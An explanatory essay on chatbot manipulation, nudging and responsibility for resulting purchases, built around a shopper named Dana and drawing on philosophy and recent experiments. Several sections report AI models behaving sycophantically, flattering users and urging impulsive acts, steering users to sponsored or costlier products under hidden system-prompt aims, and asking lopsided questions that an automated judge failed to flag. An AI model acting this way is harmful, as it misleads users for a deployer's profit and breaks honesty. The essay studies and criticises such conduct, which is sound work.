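# Manipulation and nudging by chatbots, and who answers for the decisions that result

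## How a chatbot can influence a choice

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and writes replies by predicting likely words. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS study for the Virginia legislature, cites a 2026 Pew survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them almost daily. People consult them about money, health, relationships and purchases. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists ask when a chatbot's influence over a choice is wrong and who answers for that choice.

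When people browse products at a store a chatbot has named, they often view one the chatbot recommended. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's chatbot answers to their browsing at twenty large retailers. On 44% of the days when people opened a product page at a store the chatbot had named, they viewed a product from their own answer. For a matched answer given to someone else, the figure was 1.5%. Some people may have had the product in mind before they asked, so the comparison does not prove that the chatbot changed anyone's plans.

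Suppose Dana wants headphones for her train commute. An online shop stocks three suitable pairs, at $80, $120 and $230, and she asks the assistant on the shop's website which to buy. The shop earns most on the $230 pair and would like to sell her that one. A developer trained the language model behind the assistant. A deployer, here a software firm the shop hired, turned the model into a shopping assistant and runs it. One company may have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public.

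### Where influence enters the reply

Some of the influence on Dana began before she typed anything. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further on ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores reflect correctness and safety, but also whether users like the answer, and users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. This can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update whose training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an extra signal. Users who tried the updated model before release liked it, but it flattered people, validated their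 doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of the release.

It is less clear than that episode suggests how far human taste explains such behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Whether they are depends on the ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where the user was right. The preference for agreement is therefore weak on average, but it may still matter to Dana, who mentions that in her experience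 you get what you pay for. A sycophantic assistant agrees and steers her to the $230 pair, though nobody at the shop has asked it to.

The shop can also ask. Before Dana's question reaches the model, the deployer's software puts a text in front of it, the system prompt, which sets the assistant's name, its tone, the shop's return policy and whatever else the companies want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, ranks the instructions a model receives: OpenAI's own come first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. It concedes that users may not know about the hidden messages and may have different goals from the business. (Vocabulary varies here. OpenAI calls that business the "developer", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it the "operator". In Dana's case it is the deployer.)

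A line such as "where suitable, favour the $230 pair" gives the assistant a hidden aim, meaning a goal the user isn't told about. A model can also acquire one in training. Mild wording in a prompt may be enough to change what a model recommends. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested but did not require prioritising certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The exact rates call for some caution, because when Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Just Ask for a Table*, they found three silent implementation errors, each of which had shifted a reported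 rate by tens of percentage points.

Many assistants also remember a user's past chats, purchases and stated tastes. Dana therefore doesn't have to explain again that tight headphones give her headaches, but the assistant can also use what it remembers to steer her. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In the flight experiment, with only hints in the request about the traveller's circumstances, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to apparently well-off users 64% of the time and to apparently poor ones 49% of the time. This could be innocent, since price matters less to people with money. But if the assistant remembers that Dana bought an expensive coat last winter, she may hear more about the $230 pair than a student would,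 without knowing why.

A chatbot's reply can also influence a choice through choice architecture, the general term for how options are presented, including their order, their wording and any default. An assistant can list the $230 pair first, or call it "my pick". Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to several systems, three times each. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that named a product, and Google's Gemini did so in 7%. Such wording seems to matter more than order. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. A chatbot that only showed sponsored books first sold them about as often as the search page did (27% against 22%, a difference that chance could explain), while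 one instructed to persuade reached 61%. The form of the answer also matters. In ten open models, Maier and colleagues cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% by having the user ask for a neutral comparison table first.

An assistant can steer a choice through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is much more comfortable, pair A is much better on another feature, and their battery life is equal. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort answers "comfort", but so does a shopper who cares most about A's strong feature, because the question leaves it out. The recommending program picks B for both, although on Li's scale B is worth only 0.525 to the second shopper and A is worth 0.760. When a model was explicitly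 instructed to ask lopsided questions like this one, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. A milder commercial hint changed nothing, and the shoppers were simulated, so the result doesn't measure what happens in real shops. This kind of steering can also be hard to detect. An automated judge rated all twenty of the lopsided cases it sampled as consistent with what the shopper had said.

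### How this differs from a web page or an advertisement

Shops have always put the profitable item at eye level. On a web page, though, Dana can often tell the promotion from the rest, scroll past it or block it with software. Chatbots can carry ordinary advertisements too (OpenAI extended them to 31 European markets in August 2026, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note), but promotion within the conversation itself isn't set apart from the advice. Salvi and colleagues point out that the same model answers the question, selects the products and phrases the praise.

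Unlike a banner, an assistant also adapts its reply to each thing Dana writes. If she objects that $230 is a lot for headphones, it can bring up payment by instalments, work out the cost per train journey, or drop the subject and return to it four messages later.

Nobody else sees the text the chatbot writes for Dana. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, two answers had on average only 18% of their combined products in common, though this figure is somewhat too low because the count treated variant names as different products. JCOTS observes that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt. A misleading conversation is harder for a regulator to document than a misleading poster because it exists in only one copy, and the seller may never learn of it. *Straight to the Product* found no link from the chatbot in 89% of the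 store visits that followed a recommendation, so if Dana had asked a general chatbot instead of the shop's own, the shop's records would probably show a visitor arriving from a search engine.

### Persuading, nudging, manipulating, deceiving, coercing

Plenty of influence is unobjectionable. Suppose the assistant writes that the $230 pair blocks more train noise than the others, links to the measurements, and adds that the $80 pair is lighter. If all that is true, the assistant is using rational persuasion, because it has given Dana reasons and evidence that she can weigh.

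Listing the $230 pair first gives Dana no reason to buy it, but it may still influence her. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made "nudge" the usual word for this in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food doesn't, because it forbids an option. Thaler and Sunstein hoped that nudges would help people choose better, but their definition also covers a shop steering Dana towards the pair that suits the shop. A dark pattern is a design feature that gets users to act in the company's interest rather than their own. A hypernudge is a nudge that software tailors to the individual and keeps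 adjusting using data about them, which a chatbot with a memory can do in every message.

Suppose the assistant has inferred that Dana is nervous about a new job, and writes that people who are serious about their careers don't turn up in $80 headphones. She still has all three options and has read nothing false about any of them. But the remark plays on her anxiety about the job, which has no bearing on which pair is better. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or distorts a person's reasoning without force or threats, though philosophers disagree about how to make this exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

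Coercion does change the options, by removing them or attaching threats to them. The assistant would coerce Dana if it withheld a refund the shop already owed her until she bought the $230 pair. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, for instance by telling her that the $120 pair is out of stock when it isn't. Manipulation often involves deception, but it doesn't have to. Nagging, for example, can wear a person down without any false statements.

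Real cases will not always be this easy to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both descriptions are true, but some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the first. An assistant makes a similar choice when it reports how many buyers kept the $230 pair and not how many returned it.

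Experiments on chatbot influence measure propensity, which is how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change. The flight experiment had no travellers, so it shows how models behave under pressure from a company but not whether anyone would have bought the ticket. The book experiment had 2,012 human participants, but the researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade, so its results don't show how often chatbots in shops do so.

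### Who should answer for the purchase

Dana buys the $230 pair and regrets it within a week, because they are heavy and a colleague's $120 pair does the same job. The developer trained a model whose recommendations can be swayed by hints about profit. The deployer wrote such a hint into the system prompt at the shop's request, and the shop received the money from the sale. Dana chose the $230 pair with the other two pairs on her screen.

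All four are "responsible" in the sense that they helped to cause the purchase, but that does not establish who is to blame or who owes compensation. Blame usually also requires that someone knew or should have known what they were doing and could have done otherwise. The shop manager who ordered the hint may well meet that test, while an engineer at the developer who has never heard of the shop probably does not. Compensation concerns who pays for the harm, and a company can owe it even if nobody there meant any harm. Wu and colleagues mention Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a refund under a policy that did not exist. The airline eventually had to honour the promise.

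The remaining sense is accountability, which strictly means an obligation to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. After the failed update of April 2025, OpenAI published what it had changed, called the release "the wrong call" and wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". This was a fuller explanation than most companies offer, but it only partly met the definition, because OpenAI gave it voluntarily and readers could do little about it except stop using the product.

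A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for someone to blame but nobody meets the conditions for blame. This could happen if nobody wrote a hint and the assistant pushed the $230 pair only because training had made it agree with Dana's remark about getting what you pay for. The developer would not have intended this, and the deployer could hardly have foreseen it. According to JCOTS, it is often hard or impossible to know with certainty how a model produced a particular output.

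Dana at least made the final choice herself. Suppose instead that she applies to pay in instalments and the shop's software turns her down in a second. This is an automated decision, one about a person that software makes wholly or largely by itself. The outcome never depended on her reasoning, so nobody tried to influence it, and nobody can tell her that she should have thought harder. She needs to find out why the software refused her and to reach a person with the authority to change the result, but she may be unable to do either.

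Some people hold that the remark about serious careers wrongs Dana even if she ends up delighted with her headphones, because of what it does to her as someone capable of deciding. Others reply that some pair has to come first in any list, so steering is unavoidable and the question is whether it serves her. A third group worries less about any single reply than about the few companies that can write a hidden line into millions of conversations at once. People also disagree about whether the responsibility gap is real or whether somebody in the chain could always have prevented the harm.

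Some of these disagreements are about values, and no amount of data will settle them. Others depend on facts: whether a hidden aim changes what people believe and do, whether a "sponsored" label would have helped Dana, and how much chatbots in ordinary use already pressure and flatter people. Courts and legislatures already have to decide, without those answers, who pays when a chatbot misleads a customer and what a company owes to a person its software has refused.

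## The view that manipulation wrongs the user even when it does no harm

Suppose Dana loves the $230 headphones. She wears them on every commute, would buy them again, and never wonders why the shop's assistant brought up her career. Many philosophers would still say that the remark wronged her, because it won the sale by interfering with how she makes up her mind. This view is stricter than some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

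The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation separates two questions: which kinds of influence count as manipulation (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). An answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. If manipulation means all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and if it is wrong whatever the stakes, then even a tactful word to a nervous friend is forbidden, which hardly anyone believes. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence doesn't help either. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such definitions because moral argument should point to facts that give us reasons to condemn something. If "manipulative" just meant "wrongful", calling the assistant's remark manipulative would repeat the condemnation without supporting it.

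### Why it could be wrong without harm

Harm makes manipulation worse, but it can't be the only thing wrong with it, because people also object to manipulation that is meant to help them and does. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would forgive him, but they would probably still prefer that he had found an honest way to help, which is hard to explain if only harm matters.

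The usual explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their life by their own reasons and values. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that it does this by subverting the person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but call the harm to autonomy deeper. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls this kind of damage "process harm" and holds that deception always involves it, because deception gets around a person's rational decision-making.

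Sarah Buss, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks autonomy has little to do with why manipulation is wrong. A manipulator leaves the choice to his target and usually counts on her to make it. Buss adds that an autonomous person would not want to be free of all manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, likewise holds that someone can be manipulated and fully autonomous at once, and that only experiments can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Dana fits this description, since she compared three pairs of headphones, thought about her commute and decided.

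Massimo Renzo's version of the argument seems the strongest, because it grants Buss's point and builds on it. On his account, the target still reasons, and the manipulator exploits that reasoning. The remark about serious careers works only because Dana cares about doing well and adjusts her behaviour to what she thinks a good employee would do. The assistant uses that ability for the shop's benefit. Claudia Mills had similarly argued that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad one if it moves the person. Both ideas come from Immanuel Kant's principle that one must not treat a person merely as a means. Renzo applies his account to well-meant manipulation too. Someone who manipulates Tonya for her own happiness has still imposed an end on her that she should have been free to choose or refuse.

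If Renzo is right, the complaint is about how the shop treated Dana, so her satisfaction makes no difference, and neither would a psychological test showing that her capacity to decide was intact. Experiments that measure whether people's ability to choose has shrunk can't show whether a company was entitled to use that ability in this way.

Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation isn't wrong as such, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. Gibert must then identify a separate right infringed in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and it is not obvious which right the career remark infringes, since the assistant didn't lie or take anything from Dana. Patricia Greenspan offers another alternative, which ties the wrong to the terms of the relationship between the two parties. This view has some appeal when applied to chatbots. People expect market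 traders to talk up their goods, but an assistant that offers to help someone choose has presented itself as an adviser, so the same kind of remark breaks the terms of that relationship.

### Five definitions and one message

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Klenk uses the case to show that classifying such a message requires a criterion for manipulation. Klenk does not apply the rival criteria to the message, but they give conflicting results.

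Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On a plain reading, the message is not manipulation, because the user can see that it is meant to shame them out of ordering such meals. It would count as manipulation if something else were hidden, such as the use of purchase records or the fact that the company tried twenty messages and kept the one that cut orders most. Klenk objects that the definition doesn't specify what has to be hidden. If it is how the message was produced, then any unlabelled AI text would count.

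The counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden are cases of open manipulation. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers like the house more even though they know what the smell is for. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, mentions open emotional manipulation in which the target actively cooperates. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) note in *Online manipulation* that a defender of the claim could reclassify guilt trips and other open pressure as coercion, or could distinguish knowing in general that Facebook manipulates its users from noticing it while scrolling. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation ends once people see it, users become responsible for stopping it by learning to spot it, when the company ought to be responsible.

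Robert Noggle's 1996 definition treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The standard is the manipulator's own view of what is true or fitting, so whether an assistant manipulates a user by shaming them over a takeaway depends on what the people behind the assistant think. The message is manipulative if they try to cause shame they believe is undeserved, but not if they sincerely believe it is deserved, even if they are wrong. Other writers, including Jason Hanna, ask instead whether the feeling really is misplaced, so they could count the sincere message as manipulation too. Anne Barnhill adds the condition that falling short must typically or probably be against the person's interests,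 so an assistant that shamed people into eating better might not count as manipulating them.

Emotional blackmail is the standard difficulty here. If a friend will sulk for a week unless you lend him your car, lending it may be sensible, and you needn't have made a mistake about anything. Noggle's revised account of 2025 tries to cover such cases by counting akratic choices, in which people act against their own better judgement, as another kind of mistake. On this account, nagging wears someone down until they do what they still think unwise. That may be true of some nagging, but the car example suggests that it isn't true of all pressure.

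Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a patient doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. He is free to refuse, but it would be awkward. A user who skips the next takeaway because they dread another scolding from a chatbot is in much the same position, so on this view the chatbot's message is manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview is a counterexample to defining manipulation as whatever lies between persuasion and coercion, since it is neither argument nor coercion, yet few people would call it manipulation. Defining manipulation as pressure also leaves out many cases. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, but he doesn't pressure him. Most writers on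 pressure accept this and claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others. Joel Rudinow's early definition was that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. That covers more cases but leaves it unclear what the two methods have in common.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but whose method isn't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. The manipulator need not want anyone to make a mistake. He uses whatever works, whether or not it shows people a reason. The shame message is manipulation if the system produced it because shame reduces orders. Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by asking what the system would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and comparing that with what it did write. A health assistant with that aim might have said that the meal contained more salt than the user's doctor advised.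 The difference between that message and the shame message would suggest indifference, but not prove it.

As worded, however, this criterion also seems to cover the job applicant, who chose the suit because suits work and not because it shows how well they do the job. Jongepier and Klenk see a related difficulty in cases where the manipulator owes nobody the care they omit, since it is unclear whether to call the influence benign manipulation or not manipulation at all.

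According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen holds in his 2025 book that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. He thinks the cases are united by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. An influence fits the metaphor better the more it has of certain features, such as exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want, or departing from what people expect in the situation. The shame message exploits a vulnerability, but it is fairly transparent, and a user who signed up for a strict coach may have expected it, so on this view it is manipulation to some degree. No single counterexample can refute a view of this sort, but it leads Cohen to count soothing someone's insecurities at a party as manipulation, which many people would take as a reason to doubt it.

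Suppose the company now adds a line to the app: "We use your purchase history and emotional language to discourage takeaways." The definitions differ on whether this disclosure is enough to stop the practice from being manipulative.

| Manipulation as | Does the added line solve the problem? | What the designer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Largely, if users read and understand it | Disclose the data, the aim and the method |
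| Induced mistake, by the sender's own standard | No, if the company still tries to cause shame it thinks undeserved | Never try to cause beliefs or feelings that the company itself thinks mistaken |
| Pressure | No, because the scolding still hurts | Let users ignore advice without paying a social cost |
| Indifference to reasons | No, because shame is still there for its effect | Select messages for what they explain, even if other messages cut more orders |
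| A cluster of features | Partly, by removing one feature | Reduce the suspect features, without a fixed threshold |

A designer can't simply filter out manipulative wording because, as Klenk points out, the same words, such as "you promised to give it to me!", may belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. Training a model on people's ratings of manipulation would also be a problem, since people have a doubtful record of noticing manipulation and their judgements sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. Barnhill, as Jongepier and Klenk summarise her in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, suggests asking what concerns people when they call an influence manipulative, and then whether that concern is justified. With the shame message, the concern might be the use of purchase records or the humiliation, and the designer can deal with either without settling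 on a definition. This is probably the best advice for a designer, but it is less useful to anyone who has to apply a rule containing the word "manipulation".

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most of these definitions assume that somebody is doing the manipulating. Marcia Baron observes that it would sound strange to apologise for manipulating someone without realising it. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish the general requirement that a manipulator be able to form intentions from the specific requirement that the manipulator intend something in particular, such as making another person's emotions misfire. A chatbot probably meets neither. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, expects the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions to last for some time, and notes that even people who agreed that they do would struggle to say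 which ones a given system has.

An example that Klenk takes from the designer Harry Brignull makes it hard to conclude that chatbots never manipulate anyone. A website owner runs an automated test of several page designs and lets the software install whichever sells most. The winning design turns out to contain dark patterns. Nobody picked the design because it had them, but customers face the same page that a cynical designer would have drawn.

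The most conservative solution is to attribute the intention to the people behind the system. If the shop's manager ordered the hint about the $230 pair and hoped the assistant would play on customers' worries, the manager manipulated Dana and the assistant was the tool. This fails when no human had such an intention. Tarsney mentions a political campaign whose language model writes misleading personal messages to voters without any of the staff knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a looser requirement, under which a system is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation, but then we need to decide how much care is enough. There may also be too many people involved for this approach to work. Jongepier and Klenk report an argument by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt that manipulation by systems built to maximise engagement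 is emergent, closer to a collective action than to anything one person intended.

Klenk judges a tactic by its function. The "watch next video" button on a streaming site exists to keep people watching, not to reveal reasons, so it is manipulative whatever its designers intended. The same reasoning would cover the page with the dark patterns and a habit that a chatbot picked up in training. Klenk concedes that this criterion may make every generative AI system manipulative by nature. Developers train models to produce replies that score well, and one could describe even an excellent explanation as a means to a high score. To keep the criterion useful, Klenk would have to show that a reply can have the function of revealing reasons even when the training that produced it also rewarded something else.

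Others drop the requirement and look only at what the system does to people. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing chatbots, does this for deception. Auditors first fix the facts of a test scenario, then treat a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents something material, either by conflicting with those facts or by presenting something as more settled than they support. *ASSERT* rejects defining deception as deliberate falsehood, which it considers unusable because a transcript doesn't reveal intent. The encyclopedia also mentions a compromise, which is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". This preserves the ordinary meaning of the word, but Dana would have the same complaint under either name.

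### Holding AI to a stricter standard than people

Tarsney offers the most developed account of manipulation that does not rely on intentions. On this account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from the ones they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices. Conditions are semi-ideal when someone has presented the person with all the publicly available information that bears on the question and given them enough time to think.

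Suppose Dana thinks it 50% likely that the $230 pair would suit her best, and would think it 70% likely in semi-ideal conditions, where she is better informed. A reply that lowers her estimate deceives her. A reply that raises it to 95% also deceives her, because it moves her from 20 points away from 70% to 25 points away. A reply is manipulative if it tends to make her buy a pair that she would consider, in semi-ideal conditions, worse for her than the $120 pair she would otherwise have bought.

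The conditions are only semi-ideal because she may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Tarsney wants a standard that researchers could at least roughly test on real people, without first deciding what is rational or good for them. A standard based on people's true interests would allow a chatbot to hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that they reached the justified belief that vaccines are safe. Tarsney thinks AI systems should not be paternalistic in this way for now, since in practice they would promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

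This asks more of AI than we ask of one another. An advertiser may mention that a car won a safety award and leave out that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney argues that we can tolerate such habits among people because we expect them and adjust for them, and because people are roughly equal in intelligence. AI upsets both conditions. It can write to millions of people individually, it may find ways to mislead that break no ordinary rule of honesty, and users may come to trust it as blindly as drivers trust a navigation app, which could easily route them past particular restaurants. Competition between persuaders may not restore the balance if one side gets the better system a few months earlier. Strict rules may also be easier to enforce on machines. Owain Evans and colleagues, whom Tarsney cites, point out that people can monitor AI systems more closely than each other, and that a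 machine has less of a claim to a right to lie.

These are arguments about risk and enforcement. They support stricter rules for chatbots, but they don't show that a chatbot's remark wrongs Dana more than the same remark from a salesman would. They also depend on how persuasive chatbots are in practice, which is a matter for experiments.

A more basic objection is that the standard misses the wrong that Renzo describes. If Dana would endorse her purchase after seeing all the evidence, the standard implies that the remark about serious careers did not manipulate her, however it worked. It also implies that a user who on reflection wants to give up takeaways has no complaint about the shame message, while a user who would have stood by a birthday dinner does. Tarsney accepts this focus on results and sees nothing manipulative in a system that people rightly trust leading them to wise choices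 without deliberation. This reply is persuasive for good advice that people take on trust, but weaker for shame, which the user never agreed to take on trust.

The standard is also hard to apply. Tarsney concedes that testing a single model against it directly would take thousands of hours of human work, and that companies can cheaply make new variants of a model once someone has tested it. He therefore proposes using other AI systems to check replies and add missing context, and requiring disclosure of which model wrote a text and from what prompt. In Dana's case, disclosure would have exposed the line about the $230 pair. Tarsney calls the approach "minimal paternalism" and admits that it changes the usual idea of free debate, in which speakers choose what to leave out and listeners choose what to ignore.

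### Whether anything can outweigh the wrong

Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is always wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who could manipulate her into saying where it is. Someone who thinks manipulation is always wrong would have to say that Irving shouldn't do it.

Two milder positions remain. On the first, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, which a stronger reason may outweigh. Irving should manipulate Tonya if that is the only way to find the bomb, but if honest means would work just as surely, he should use them. On the second, manipulation is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that we should presume it is wrong, but in some circumstances, such as a bluff at poker, the presumption fails and there is no moral reason against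 it. Baron combines the two, holding that some manipulation is innocent and that other considerations can outweigh the wrong in the rest.

For the health assistant, much depends on what the user agreed to. Klenk notes that some people may willingly adopt an assistant that uses manipulative tactics on them, but leaves open whether that makes the tactics legitimate. One could say that such a user has turned the scolding into something like a game, so the presumption fails. Without such an agreement, the company would have to show that the benefit to health outweighs the wrong. That may be harder for the company than for the interrogator, because the assistant could just as easily have written a plain sentence about the salt. To justify shaming the user, the company would need evidence that the plain sentence doesn't work and that shaming improves health enough to matter.

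Cohen rejects the presumption itself. His 2025 book accepts that manipulation is often bad but denies that it is inherently so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his stronger claim that it is "not even typically bad". He argues that manipulation seems bad because people think of the extreme cases, while most of it helps people get past awkwardness and misunderstanding, and they could hardly live together without it. The encyclopedia objects that this stretches the word beyond its ordinary use, since calling an influence manipulation is normally a criticism, and that one would still have to explain why the bad cases are bad.

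Even if Cohen is right about ordinary social life, his argument does less to excuse companies than it might appear to. A chatbot that puts a nervous user at ease before explaining a diagnosis is easing the sort of friction he has in mind. The shame message creates friction where there was none, and the career remark uses an anxiety that Dana would have been glad to forget while shopping. Someone who agrees with Cohen can condemn both messages, but only for what they do to the user, because on his view the fact that they are manipulative does not count against them.

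## The view that steering is unavoidable and can serve the user

Suppose the shop's assistant had listed all three pairs with their prices, and had named the $120 pair first because it remembered that tight headphones give Dana headaches and the $230 pair is heavy. It would still have steered her, but it is hard to see what she could complain about. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) defend this kind of steering in *Libertarian Paternalism*. They call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off, and also libertarian if people remain free to choose something else.

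### Something has to come first

Thaler and Sunstein imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She can arrange it to make her customers better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. Hardly anyone would recommend the last two, yet the first is paternalism. She can't avoid choosing, because the food has to go somewhere.

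Defaults, the outcomes that follow when a person does nothing, raise the same problem. An employer can enrol new staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out, or enrol only those who opt in. Thaler and Sunstein point out that no law of nature makes the starting contribution zero. Forcing everyone to decide isn't neutral either, since it also raises enrolment, and many employees would rather not decide.

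A chatbot is in the same position as the cafeteria director every time it replies. When Dana asks for headphones, the chatbot must list one pair first, even in a table, and choose which of many facts to mention. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein concludes that objecting to nudging as such is pointless, though people may reasonably object to particular nudges.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The crowding made some bumping inevitable, but it doesn't excuse bumping the rival out on purpose.

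This reply is right, but it weakens Thaler and Sunstein's argument less than it might seem to, because they don't rely on inevitability to excuse every nudge. A director who wanted to fatten her customers would also have to put the food in some order. Their argument defeats the demand that a chatbot not influence people at all. To tell a good arrangement from a bad one, they still have to ask what it does for people. The argument also covers only part of what a chatbot does, since Dana's assistant had to put some pair first but didn't have to bring up her career.

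### People often fail to do what they want

Thaler and Sunstein argue, on welfare grounds, that people often make choices they would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and enough willpower. In one study they describe, Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler showed employees the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

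Small changes can have large effects on saving. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatic enrolment raised initial participation in a retirement plan from 49% to 86%, although most employees in plans with matching contributions join eventually anyway. In a programme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their saving rate from 3.5% to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Because they had volunteered, the result doesn't show what the programme would do for everyone, but it suggests that some people want help doing what they already intend to do.

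A nudge aimed at everybody may fail to help the people who need it most. Sunstein (2024) cites evidence in *Brave New World?* that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people without it, who may only feel sad and ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks follow a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A nudge can therefore make the average diet healthier and still leave people worse off overall.

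Sunstein's remedy is the "choice engine", a tool that recommends one or more options after people describe themselves and what they want. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. A chatbot can already do this. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and its list of breeds almost perfectly matched his tastes.

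Sunstein also wants choice engines to correct people's mistakes. One study he cites found that car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents, even after the researchers allowed for the normal discount on future money. A choice engine could show buyers the running costs and rank cars as good, better and best for them, while leaving every car on sale. It could also show a second ranking that also counts the harm emissions do to other people.

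Some choice engines would be more paternalistic than others. One might only present a menu, while another might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require extra clicks before someone picked a retirement plan with high fees. Sunstein calls such obstacles "light patterns" because they help consumers rather than harm them, as dark patterns do. An engine that did not offer the plan at all would no longer be nudging.

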